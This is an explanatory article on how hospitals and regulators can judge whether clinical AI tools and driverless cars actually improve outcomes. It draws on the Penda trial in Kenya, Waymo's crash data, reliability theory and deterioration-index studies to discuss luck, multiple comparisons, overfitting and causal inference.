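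Korom and colleagues then compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. The team included staff from Penda and from OpenAI, which made the underlying model. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. When the clinics phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

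The later randomised trial covered more than 9,600 patients at 16 clinics. Its researchers chose in advance treatment failure within 14 days as the main outcome, and they compared the AI tool with the same electronic record without the AI, according to ReachMD, a site for clinicians. The results below come from the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

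| If the purpose is… | The trial found… | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| fewer treatment failures within 14 days | 2.2% with the tool, 2.0% without | not shown |
| better treatment plans | higher ratings from clinicians who did not know which group they were rating | achieved |
| less use of antibiotics | similar prescribing rates | not shown |
| lower spending on antibiotics | lower costs, in an exploratory analysis | promising |
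| more satisfied patients | the same satisfaction in both groups | not shown |

A health ministry might want the tool to help patients recover more often, while a clinic might want it to help its officers plan treatment better. Both could quote the trial accurately, but they would disagree about whether the tool works, solely because they want different things from it.

Better plans presumably matter because they lead to better health, so the clinic's goal is partly a means to the ministry's. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, offers a reason why plans improved but health didn't measurably improve: many complaints in primary care clear up by themselves, so better reasoning may change few outcomes. Serious outcomes are also so rare that a trial might need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect. Rates of hospitalisation and death were similar in the two groups,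 but a trial of this size could also have missed a modest increase in either.

epocrates, a reference service for doctors, suggests that future trials may have to measure the process of care, or a combination of outcomes, instead of clinical events. Such trials would be affordable, but they would leave the ministry's question open. The comparator also limits the result to places where care without the tool is about as good as it was in these clinics. Richard Riley, another of the researchers, says that richer health systems, where standards are already high, need their own evaluation.

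### A poor adviser can be a good teacher

Korom and colleagues also found that, over the course of their earlier study, the share of visits in which officers with the tool first got a red signal fell from 45% to 35%. The officers seem to have learned to avoid mistakes before the tool flagged them. Teaching and advising are different purposes, and a November 2026 experiment found that they can call for different tools.

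*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) had 300 novices look at images of white blood cells and give the probability that each cell was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They first judged 100 cells and learned the right answer after each one. They then judged another 100 and saw the prediction of an AI model that was right about 94% of the time. Finally, they judged cells with no AI and no feedback.

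All three groups saw predictions from the same model, but in different forms. One group saw the model's original probabilities, which were too close to 50% given how often the model was right. Another saw corrected probabilities, which matched the model's accuracy and so were mostly close to 0% or 100%. The third saw only "blast" or "non-blast".

The novices were at first far more confident than their skill justified. Among those who had seen the overcautious probabilities, calibration error, the average squared gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, fell from 0.063 to 0.041. That is roughly a drop in the typical gap from 25 percentage points to 20. The other two groups hardly changed. The overcautious display itself had an error of 0.036, compared with 0.005 for the corrected one, so the display that most improved the novices' calibration was a much worse guide to how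 far to trust the model.

All three groups of novices became slightly better at telling the cells apart, by 3 or 4 percentage points, and no group clearly improved more than the others. The group with the cautious display had apparently picked up a general habit of being less certain, without learning which cells deserved more doubt. That habit may not last, because the test came in the same session as the training. The same display might also teach an expert who was already too cautious to be even less certain.

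The experiment did not measure how well people decide using each display. In earlier research that the paper cites, people made more accurate decisions when an AI adviser expressed more certainty. This suggests that a hospital would want the bolder display for diagnosis and the cautious one for training.

### Choosing the purpose afterwards

The researchers registered their main calibration analysis before collecting the data. The same result would deserve much less confidence if they had set out to test an adviser, found it badly calibrated, and then looked for something it was good at.

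One reason is chance. Suppose a triage tool has no effect, and the hospital tracks ten unrelated measures, such as waiting times, complaints and return visits. Each measure is equally likely to come out slightly better or slightly worse than before, so the chance that at least one comes out better is 1 − 0.5^10, or 99.9%. If the standard is strict enough that a useless tool would pass on any one measure only 5% of the time, the chance of passing on at least one of the ten falls to 40%. But five outcomes, four groups of patients and three time periods give 60 possible purposes, and with 60 tries the chance of passing at least once rises to 95%. Real measures overlap, which lowers these figures, but a hospital with a large database can easily try more than 60.

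Choosing the tool's purpose after seeing the results would make success easy even without any luck. If the department had bought tool A, it could announce that the tool catches 19 crises out of 20. With tool B, it could announce that the tool is right 95% of the time and orders only 46 needless stays. Both statements are true, but each assumes a value of C that suits the tool the department bought. Hardly any tool is bad at everything, so a purpose picked to fit the results will nearly always be one that the tool achieves.

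People sometimes discover a tool's real use late, as Penda may have done when its officers began to avoid red signals. The sensible response is to treat the new purpose as a hypothesis and test it on new cases. The Kenyan trial's researchers had committed in advance to judging the tool by treatment failure, so they could report the better treatment plans without presenting them as the result they had been looking for.

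### Intended use in law

Medical-device law similarly requires manufacturers to commit to a stated purpose. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, defines a device's intended purpose as the use the manufacturer states in its labels, instructions, sales material and clinical evaluation. The manufacturer needs clinical evidence that the device is safe and performs as claimed in that use. US regulations treat a device as effective if it gives clinically significant results in a significant portion of the target population when used as intended and under its intended conditions.

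The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the makers of high-risk systems to test them against metrics and thresholds that they have defined beforehand and that suit the intended purpose. The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for many of these systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to December 2027 at the latest for most of them, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. A tool already on sale to hospitals may therefore not have been through such a test.

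These rules leave a gap because the manufacturer writes the intended purpose. A company can describe its software as flagging patients for a doctor to review, which is fairly easy to demonstrate, and sell it to a hospital that hopes for fewer deaths. US law also exempts some software from device regulation if it supports clinicians' decisions and lets them review the basis of its recommendations for themselves. Even good evidence that a tool can flag possible sepsis does not show that a department can rely on it to decide who goes home.

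## How many good outcomes does it take to rule out luck?

Suppose the emergency department decided before the first patient arrived that its goal was fewer crises within a week of going home. It still has to work out whether luck could explain 60 patients without a crisis. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume for now that patients' outcomes are independent and that the department hears about every crisis.

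### What sixty clean cases rule out

If each patient who goes home has a probability p of a crisis, the chance that 60 in a row have none is (1 − p)^60. With a risk of 10%, that chance is 0.2%, so the department can be fairly sure its tool is not that dangerous. With a risk of 1%, the chance is 55%, so a clean record would not be surprising.

Statisticians usually calculate the failure rate at which a record with no failures would occur 5% of the time, and call it the 95% upper confidence bound. For 60 cases, solving (1 − p)^60 = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or about 4.9%. The rule of three approximates this bound by dividing 3 by the number of cases without a failure, which here gives 5%.

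*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of evidence about self-driving cars, explains that if the true failure rate were above the 95% bound, a clean record this long would appear at most 5% of the time. This is easy to misread as a 95% probability that the true rate is below the bound. Calculating that probability requires a prior, which is a judgment of how likely the various failure rates were, made before seeing the record.

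Suppose 2% of similar patients have a crisis when doctors decide alone. With a bound of 4.9%, the tool could still more than double that risk. The department would need 149 cases in a row without a crisis to bring the bound down to 2%, which would show only that the tool was unlikely to be worse than the doctors.

### Telling a useless tool from a better one

The hospital might have bought either a useless tool, which leaves the risk at 2%, or a better one, which halves it to 1%. The chance that 60 patients all have good outcomes is 30% with the useless tool (0.98^60) and 55% with the better one (0.99^60). Since this result could easily occur with either tool, it is weak evidence of which one the hospital bought.

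The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the record supports one explanation over the other. Here it is 55% divided by 30%, or about 1.8. Someone can update their earlier odds on the better tool by multiplying them by 1.8. A doctor who thought the two tools equally likely should move from 50% to 65%. One who thought that only a tenth of the tools on sale do any good should move from 10% to 17%.

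| Clean cases in a row | Upper bound on failure rate | Chance with the useless tool | Chance with the better tool | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 30% | 55% | 1.8 |
| 149 | 2.0% | 5% | 22% | 4.5 |
| 295 | 1.0% | 0.3% | 5% | 20 |

A ratio of 20 would turn even odds into a probability of 95%. Reaching that ratio takes about 295 clean cases, because (0.99/0.98)^295 is about 20. But the better tool would get through 295 patients without a crisis only 5% of the time, so a hospital that required such a record would reject nearly every tool that halves the risk.

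Counting the crises makes more sense than demanding that there be none. Each crisis halves the odds that the tool is the better one, since the better tool produces crises half as often. Each healthy patient raises those odds by about 1%, so one crisis cancels out about 68 healthy patients. A record of 1,000 patients with 10 crises has a likelihood ratio of about 23, which makes it slightly stronger evidence than 295 patients with none.

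All of this assumes that the department knows the base rate is exactly 2%. If the patients were mostly young people with sprained ankles and the true figure was 0.1%, a useless tool would have a clean record 94% of the time. The usual way to avoid guessing is a trial with two groups, or arms, in which chance decides which patients the tool is used for. The standard formula for the number of patients in each arm is

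n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the risks without and with the tool. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With risks of 2% and 1%, n comes to about 2,300, and the trial would expect about 46 crises in one arm and 23 in the other. At 20 patients a week, the department would need more than four years to enrol both arms. If the tool cut the risk only by a quarter, to 1.5%, each arm would need about 10,800 patients. The Kenyan trial ran into the same problem with serious harms.

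A hospital doesn't always have to wait for 95% certainty. If the tool is cheap and the doctors can overrule it, a 65% chance that it halves the risk may be a good enough reason to keep using it while the hospital records more outcomes, though it is a poor reason to let the tool decide without them.

### When patients share a fate

The calculations so far treat the 60 patients as 60 separate tests of the tool, which they may not be. Patients who arrive on the same shift share a doctor and a laboratory, and may have caught flu in the same outbreak. If the tool works well on one of them, it will probably work well on the others for the same reasons, so the second patient adds less evidence than the first.

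Statisticians often correct for this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here m is the number of cases in each group, and ρ is the correlation within a group, which runs from 0 if the cases are unrelated to 1 if they all turn out alike. Suppose the 60 patients came in six shifts of ten. With a correlation of 0.1, they are worth about 32 independent patients, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 4.9% to about 9%. With a correlation of 1, they are worth six, and the bound is 39%. (The formula was designed for averages, so it is only a rough guide to clean records.)

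Failures also cluster on difficult cases. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss this for a common safety measure in which separate teams write several versions of a program so that one version can compensate for another's mistakes. In experiments, this made systems more reliable, but by much less than if the versions had failed independently. If one version fails on an input, the input is probably hard, so the next version is more likely to fail on it too.

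A hospital would face the same problem if it bought a second triage tool to check the first. Say 2% of patients are hard to judge, such as elderly people with sepsis but no fever, and each tool independently misses half of these and nobody else. Each tool then misses 1% of all patients. Both tools would miss the same patient once in 200 cases, compared with once in 10,000 if their misses were independent across all patients.

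Hard cases also weaken the original record. If they make up 2% of arrivals, there is a 30% chance that the 60 patients included none. The department would then have tested its tool only on patients the tool was certain to get right.

### Disasters too rare to count

A crisis rate of 2% is high by engineering standards. Littlewood and Strigini were writing about systems such as the flight controls of airliners, for which the usual requirement was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

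Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer can conclude when a program has run for a time t₀ without failing. They assumed that failures strike at random at some constant but unknown rate, and that the observer begins with no idea what the rate is. They represented this ignorance with what amounts to a flat prior, which treats every possible rate as equally likely. The chance that the program survives for a further time t is then

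t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, this is one half. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the observer should give the program even odds of lasting another 1,000 hours, but only a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. To give it even odds of lasting another billion hours, the observer would need to have already watched it run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without a failure.

The result is nearly the same for the department. If it starts with a flat prior on the tool's failure rate, then after 60 cases without a failure, the probability that the next patient will be fine is 61/62, or 98.4%. But the probability that the next 60 will all be fine is 61/121, or just over half.

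The flat prior is open to challenge because it spreads belief evenly over all failure rates, however high, and few engineers would expect a carefully built flight control system to fail every minute. A common alternative gives more weight to low rates and raises the chance of a second clean period from 50% to 71%. Under that prior, an observer would still need 333 million clean hours before giving even odds of a billion more. Littlewood and Strigini argue that one can quibble over how to represent ignorance, but no choice of prior will close a gap of several orders of magnitude. Testers who can manage only 1,000 hours and need to show a typical time to failure of a million hours essentially have to believe that figure before they start testing.

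Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from the testing of a military-style command and control system, where engineers removed each fault after it caused a failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Engineers find the faults that cause frequent failures early, and the remaining faults rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and checking for one requires running the software for a long time again.

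In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited the argument after 20 years. They thought it still held, but complained that other people had read fixed numerical limits into it. The reliability anyone can establish depends on the system and on how much testing they can do. Faster computers had made it feasible to run very long tests in simulation, but such tests leave doubt about whether the simulation is accurate and whether each simulated answer was judged correctly.

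Another approach is to deploy the system gradually. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes one such scheme for self-driving cars, called confidence bootstrapping. The developer starts with a small deployment, cautiously estimates the chance that the cars will run without failure for a limited period, and expands the deployment as safe operation improves the estimate. This keeps the early risk small, but the public still bears it.

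### Two hundred and seventy-one million miles

Fatal crashes are so rare per mile that they raise the same difficulty. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculates how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. The American death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 3 divided by that rate, or 275 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

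The figure is a minimum, because it assumes that no deaths occur. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish the cars' safety by test-driving alone before selling them.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objected that such calculations, including RAND's, rely on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection doesn't apply to the 275 million figure, which comes from an exact formula. RAND's larger figures do use the bell curve, but they are for scenarios with dozens of deaths, where the approximation is usually reasonable.

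Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has almost reached the lower figure. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, most of them in commercial service. Waymo compares its crashes with an estimate of how many human drivers would have had over the same distance on ordinary streets in the same places. By that comparison, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or worse, or about 3 of these more serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. If the estimate for human drivers is even roughly right, luck cannot explain a gap that large.

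The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published a separate analysis in July 2026. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covers crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. Companies had to report even trivial scrapes to the federal government, whereas human drivers often report nothing, so the researchers read each crash description and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They judged a police report at least possible in 22% of 736 crashes. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* says the researchers could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, because no other company's mileage was available.

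Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. With 64 crashes, the 95% range for the reduction is 60% to 75%, far above zero.

The results differ from city to city, and so do the two analyses.

| City | Waymo's analysis: injury crashes, to June 2026 | Teoh and colleagues: police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 |
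|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% lower | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 90% lower | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 65% lower | 71% lower |
| Austin | 84% lower | 3% higher |
| Atlanta | 87% lower | not included |
| All together | 82% lower | 68% lower |

In Austin, the difference may well be due to luck. Teoh and colleagues counted only two Waymo crashes there in 555,000 miles, which is compatible with a true crash rate anywhere from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in the city.

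More driving would not settle the disagreement over San Francisco, because the two analyses use very different estimates of how often human drivers crash. Waymo puts the human rate there at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo adjusts for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, which raises its estimate by about half. It also gives more weight to the streets where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues make neither adjustment, and their human drivers come from the whole urban area, including Oakland and other places where Waymo's taxis did not then operate.

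Adjusting for location makes sense because crash rates vary within a city. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues report in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that one driverless service in San Francisco did its early testing in areas with fewer crashes than the county average. After the commercial launch, its cars moved into busier districts, where the expected human crash rate was over 30% above that average. The IIHS benchmark therefore probably makes human drivers in San Francisco look safer than they are, but Waymo's depends on more assumptions, and Scanlon and his co-authors all work for Waymo.

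Both analyses have other problems. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS study's crashes, 31 had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. Waymo replies that its cars also set off far fewer airbags, which inflate whether or not anyone is aboard. Teoh and colleagues add that beating the average driver doesn't make a car safe, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones.

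The evidence on fatal crashes is much thinner. Teoh and colleagues found none involving Waymo in 50 million miles, against 4,895 driver involvements in 222 billion miles of human driving. At the human rate, 50 million miles would produce an average of 1.1 involvements, and there would be none 33% of the time, which is about the chance that a useless triage tool would handle 60 patients without a crisis.

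For the longer record, Waymo includes fatal crashes among the serious ones and doesn't count them separately. It explains that it has not driven far enough in these areas to detect a significant difference in deaths alone. The 271 million miles therefore can't be compared directly with RAND's 275 million, which have to be free of deaths.

Scanlon and colleagues calculate that the United States had 1.20 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2024, which lowers the requirement to about 250 million miles without a death. A single death would raise it to about 395 million. The death rate is a national figure for every kind of road, including the freeways that Waymo's comparison leaves out.

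### Choosing a winner from twenty

The hospital may have tried more than one tool, which creates the same problem as checking one tool against many purposes. Suppose it tests 20 useless tools on 60 patients each. Each has a 30% chance of a clean record, so about six will have one. If the hospital buys one of the six and shows visitors its record, they will see 60 good outcomes out of 60, just as if the hospital had tested no others.

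Selective reporting can also mislead when the tests are spread across hospitals. If 20 hospitals each try a useless tool and only the pleased ones give talks about it, the audience hears about six successes. The same worry applies to companies that choose whether to publish. Waymo is the only operator of driverless cars to have released enough mileage for outsiders to work out its crash rate, and a company with a worse record would have less reason to do so. Even being the luckiest of a few dozen companies cannot explain 3 serious crashes instead of 58, but because companies choose whether to publish, Waymo's record is little evidence about driverless cars in general.

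Someone who picks the best performers should expect them to do worse next time. The six clean tools had no crises among their 360 patients, but they would have about seven among the next 360 without any change in the tools. They were chosen partly for their good luck, which doesn't carry over. Extreme results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, which statisticians call regression to the mean.

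In the IIHS study, Waymo's driverless cars in Phoenix had one police-reportable crash in 328,000 miles in 2021, a rate of 3.05 per million miles. They had none in 454,000 miles in 2022, 10 in 6.5 million miles in 2023 (1.53 per million), and 20 in 20.9 million miles in 2024 (0.96 per million). Both the worst rate and the best came from the two years with the least driving. Waymo's software and routes also changed over this period, so luck may not explain all of the variation. But at the four-year average rate of 1.10 per million, the cars had a 61% chance of having no crashes in 2022.

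Regression to the mean can also make a useless tool look effective. Suppose 50 hospitals each send home 300 patients in a quarter, and the true crisis rate is 2% in all of them. The average hospital will have six crises, but the unluckiest will probably have about 12. If the health service then installs a useless tool in that hospital, the hospital will probably have about six crises the next quarter, and the tool will seem to have halved the number. Buyers are especially likely to make this mistake because they look for new tools when things have gone badly.

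### Testing on the same data twice

Developers can run into the selection problem without comparing finished products. To build a predictive tool, they use the same past cases to choose a rule and to estimate its accuracy, which Grote and colleagues call double dipping. They choose the rule that fits those cases best, but part of the fit comes from accidents in the data that new cases won't share. The rule's success rate is therefore usually higher on the old cases than on new ones.

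The danger, known as overfitting, grows as the rule becomes more flexible. A straight line fitted to a scatter of points hardly moves if one point shifts, but a curve with several bends can change shape entirely because it follows individual points more closely. Grote and colleagues give the extreme case of a deep neural network trained on pure noise, which fits the noise closely and then fails on new data.

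Investors meet the same problem in backtests, which apply a trading rule to past prices to see how much money it would have made. Suppose an analyst tries 20 price levels at which to buy, 10 at which to sell and 5 holding periods, for a total of 1,000 rules. If none of them is any good and each has an even chance of beating the market in a given year, a particular rule has a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning ten years running. (Similar rules tend to win together, but treating them as independent gives the right idea.) The analyst can expect to find about ten rules that failed in a single year and about one with a perfect ten-year record, which still has only a 50% chance of beating the market next year.

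Developers usually guard against lucky results by setting some cases aside as a test set and using them only to measure the finished tool. Grote and colleagues point out that every case held back for testing leaves one fewer to learn from. They also stress that a test set works only once. If developers look at the result, adjust the tool and test it again on the same cases, they begin to choose a tool for its luck on those cases.

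Choosing the best-scoring version of a tool can make it look much more reliable than it is, even when nobody intends this. If 100 versions are each right 80% of the time and are tested on the same 400 cases, chance will typically move each score by about 2 percentage points in either direction. If the versions make unrelated mistakes, the best of them will score about 85%, but it will still be right only 80% of the time on new cases. Real versions of a tool tend to make many of the same mistakes, which makes the gap smaller.

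### Fresh cases and fixed rules

The simplest remedy is to test the winner on cases that weren't used to choose it. If the hospital tries each of its six clean but useless tools on another 60 patients, about two will stay clean, and after a third round probably one or none will. The hospital has to count each new round separately, because including the first 60 patients would also include the luck that got the tools selected.

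Another remedy is to demand stronger evidence when there have been more tries. The most common version, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable chance of a false success by the number of tries. For a single tool and a limit of 5%, the hospital needs 149 clean cases to rule out a crisis rate of 2%. For 20 tools, the limit for each falls to 0.25%, and the hospital needs 297 clean cases per tool, only about twice as many. But a tool that halves the risk would hardly ever pass, so with many candidates it is better to compare numbers of crises in a proper trial.

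The correction also depends on an accurate count of the tries. A hospital knows how many tools it tested, but it may not know that the company selling one of them built 300 versions and kept the best. Testing the tool on fresh cases protects the hospital however many versions the company built, which is a strong reason to prefer it.

Fixing the rules in advance also limits a subtler choice, which is when to start and stop counting. With a useless tool, the department can expect about 20 crises among 1,000 patients, but there will almost certainly be a run of at least 60 patients without one. A department head could report a clean record by reviewing the tool at the end of such a run, or by restarting the count after each crisis because staff "have learned from it". Deciding beforehand to judge the tool on the first 1,000 patients prevents both.

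Scanlon and colleagues recommend something similar for driverless cars. They say developers should publish the human benchmarks before comparing their cars with them, and should justify the period each comparison covers. Waymo has already published a benchmark for fatal crashes. It plans to make the comparison once it has driven far enough to detect a difference, based on calculations done beforehand.

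## Did the tool bring about the good outcomes?

A long enough record can rule out luck without showing that the tool caused the good outcomes. Suppose the emergency department keeps counting until it has sent 6,000 patients home on the tool's advice, and 1% of them have a crisis within a week. The margin of error is now about a quarter of a percentage point either way. But the department still doesn't know whether the rate without the tool would have been 2%, 1%, or half a percent. If it would have been half a percent, the tool is doing harm.

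### The outcome nobody observes

A counterfactual outcome is what would have happened in the same case under a different decision. For example, a woman goes home from hospital on the tool's advice and is well a week later. Without the tool, her doctors might have kept her in, and she might have been just as well. They cannot both send her home and keep her in, so only one of the two outcomes can be observed.

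A study therefore has to find other patients to stand in for the missing outcomes. The difference it observes between the two groups has two parts:

observed difference = effect of the tool + difference the groups would have shown anyway

A larger sample makes the left-hand side more precise but does not shrink the last term. With 600,000 patients instead of 6,000, the department would know its crisis rate ten times more precisely but be no closer to knowing what the tool contributed. Study designs differ mainly in how well they deal with the last term.

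| Design | Stand-in for the missing outcomes | Explanations it removes | Explanations it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record with no comparison | None, or a guess | None | Easy cases, good staff and everything else |
| Before and after | The hospital's earlier patients | Lasting features of the hospital, such as its location | Anything that changed over time, including regression to the mean |
| Before and after, with an untreated group | Earlier patients, adjusted for the change in a group without the tool | Changes that affected both groups equally | Changes that affected only the group with the tool |
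| Staggered rollout | Hospitals still waiting for the tool in the same month | Seasons and trends that all the hospitals share | Early adopters that were already improving; other changes that arrived with the tool |
| Randomised trial | Patients or wards that chance left without the tool | Systematic differences between the groups at the start, measured or not | Luck; other changes that arrived with the tool |

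To estimate the tool's effect, we subtract the change in the untreated group from the change in the treated group. If crises in the department fall from 2.0% to 1.5% after it installs the tool, while those at a nearby hospital without the tool fall from 2.1% to 1.7%, the estimated effect of the tool is a drop of 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.5. This assumes that the department and the nearby hospital would have improved by the same amount without the tool.

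### Fewer deaths in eleven hospitals

The Epic Deterioration Index, built into a widely used American patient-record system, scores hospital patients from 0 to 100 to estimate which of them are about to get much worse. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic deterioration index falls short* reports on a comparison in which the index predicted less accurately than some of its rivals. A spokesperson for Epic, the manufacturer, replied that at RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey hospital group, the index had helped save an estimated 100 lives, and the death rate among patients transferred to intensive care had fallen by nearly 30% within six months.

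The second figure could improve even if the tool saved no lives. Suppose a hospital used to transfer 100 patients, of whom 30 died. Alerts then lead it to transfer another 40 patients who are less sick, two of whom die, as they would have on the ward. The death rate among transferred patients drops from 30% to 23%, even though the same people die.

In July 2026, Thomas Nahass and colleagues published a much better comparison from the same hospital group in *NEJM AI*. It covers 23,132 patients who reached the index's highest-risk category. When a patient's score passes 60, the system sends a phone alert to the rapid response team, critical-care staff who come to the bedside. The main result, reported in Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*, is that the share of the patients studied who died fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the rollout.

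Those percentages imply a 24% fall in the odds of death. After adjustment for differences in the patients' risk, the fall was 18%, so the later patients were probably somewhat less sick to begin with. An 18% fall in the odds would lower the death rate from 23.1% to about 19.8%, which would still be a large benefit, with roughly one fewer death for every 30 high-risk patients.

The study also reported that the adjusted odds of death hardly changed (a ratio of 0.99) for patients whose scores stayed just below the alert threshold. This makes several rival explanations less likely, because a mild winter, better nursing throughout the hospitals or a change in how they recorded deaths should have lowered recorded deaths on both sides of the threshold.

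The comparison group can't rule out the effects of changes that reached only the sicker patients, and the hospitals made at least one such change. In *Using AI to find patients who are getting sicker quicker* (Southwick, 2026), Andy Anderson, a co-author of the study and the hospital group's chief medical officer, says the project led the hospitals to standardise their rapid response teams and make sure a full team was available around the clock. A team like that might save lives whether a computer or a worried nurse called it.

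The number of team visits also suggests that something besides extra alerts contributed to the benefit. Teams saw patients in 25.3% of high-risk hospital stays before the rollout and 37.5% after it, about 12 more visits per 100 stays. The adjusted results imply about three fewer deaths per 100 stays. If the extra visits produced the whole benefit, more than one in four of them would have had to save a life, which seems too many. Some of the benefit may have come from teams getting sooner to patients they would have seen anyway, or from better care once they arrived. Rutgers Health reports that the researchers credit a combination of staff training, greater awareness and alerts, and that one senior author credits "the partnership around the algorithm".

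The high-risk group may also have changed. The score depends on vital signs and nursing assessments, and if newly trained staff recorded these more often, they would have caught more of the score's brief spikes above 60 in patients who were never in much danger. Adding such patients to the group lowers its death rate, and adjusting for risk may only partly correct for this.

The study gives fairly good evidence that the whole programme reduced deaths, and weaker evidence that the index did. Pennic (2026) is less careful in the press article *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, writing that the study "proved" the alerts drove the reduction. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, writes only that the two were "associated".

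### Comparing doctors who responded with doctors who didn't

An influential 2022 study of TREWS, a sepsis warning system developed at Johns Hopkins University, instead compared patients by whether a clinician promptly confirmed the system's alert. Adams, Henry and colleagues followed 590,736 patients at five hospitals while the system was running, and analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis whose alert came before anyone had started antibiotics. After adjustment for how sick the patients were, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did.

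The hospitals used TREWS for all 6,877 patients. The study compares prompt responses with slow ones, so it provides little evidence of what would have happened without the tool. Doctors might have noticed many of the promptly confirmed cases just as quickly on their own.

Prompt responses may also coincide with other advantages. A doctor who answers an alert within three hours may be more attentive or have fewer patients that night, and either would help the patient regardless of the alert. Patients with confusing symptoms may wait longer to have their alerts confirmed and also be more likely to die. Adjusting for recorded severity corrects for some of this, but records don't usually show how puzzling a patient looked. The RWJBarnabas study avoids this particular problem because it counts all high-risk patients after the rollout, including those whose alerts the staff ignored.

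### Rollouts and thresholds

Hospital groups can learn more from a rollout if they install a tool at a few sites at a time. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (2020) describes a warning system in which nurses working remotely reviewed the records of patients with high scores and contacted the local response team. The researchers compared patients who set off an alert with patients who would have set one off at hospitals that did not yet have the system. The risk of dying within 30 days was 16% lower with the system (95% confidence interval, 10% to 22%).

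Because both kinds of hospital were treating patients over the same period, a mild winter can't easily explain this result. The analysis still has to account for the date, since most patients with the tool come from the later months and most without it from the earlier ones. In a comment on the newsletter Sensible Medicine, a reader makes this point about a sepsis-screening trial and adds that the design, unlike an ordinary randomised trial, has no built-in protection against trends over time. Choosing the order of the hospitals at random helps with a separate problem, that the best-run hospitals may volunteer to go first.

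Another method, called a regression discontinuity design, compares patients just above and just below the alert threshold. At Stanford's hospital, the Deterioration Index sent an alert at a score of 65, as The Hospitalist explains. A patient who scores 65 is hardly sicker than one who scores 64, but only the first sets off an alert. If outcomes change sharply at that point, the alert is the likely cause. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) applied this method to 9,938 patients and found that the alert led to a 10.4-percentage-point drop in the share who had a visit from the rapid response team, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest.

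This is good evidence that the alert changed something, at least for patients near the threshold. It is less clear what changed, because two of the three events are decisions by staff. At Stanford, a visit from the response team counted as a bad outcome that the alert was supposed to prevent. At RWJBarnabas, the index was supposed to save lives through more of these visits, so an increase would count as the programme working.

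### Two favourable trials

A randomised trial assigns the tool by chance, so on average the groups would have had the same outcomes without it. The last term in the equation above then differs from zero only by chance, and a large trial can make that difference small. Randomisation also balances, on average, differences that nobody thought to measure, and it doesn't require assuming that two hospitals would have improved by the same amount.

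NEJM Journal Watch summarises a trial of a hospital warning system across about 60,000 admissions. The trial randomly assigned 74 hospital units, not individual patients, to use the system or continue as usual. In the units with the system, 0.55% of patients died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. The software works from nurses' records and treats unusually close monitoring as a sign that a nurse is concerned. The tool partly passes on what nurses already suspect, so it might do little in a hospital with too few nurses to monitor patients closely.

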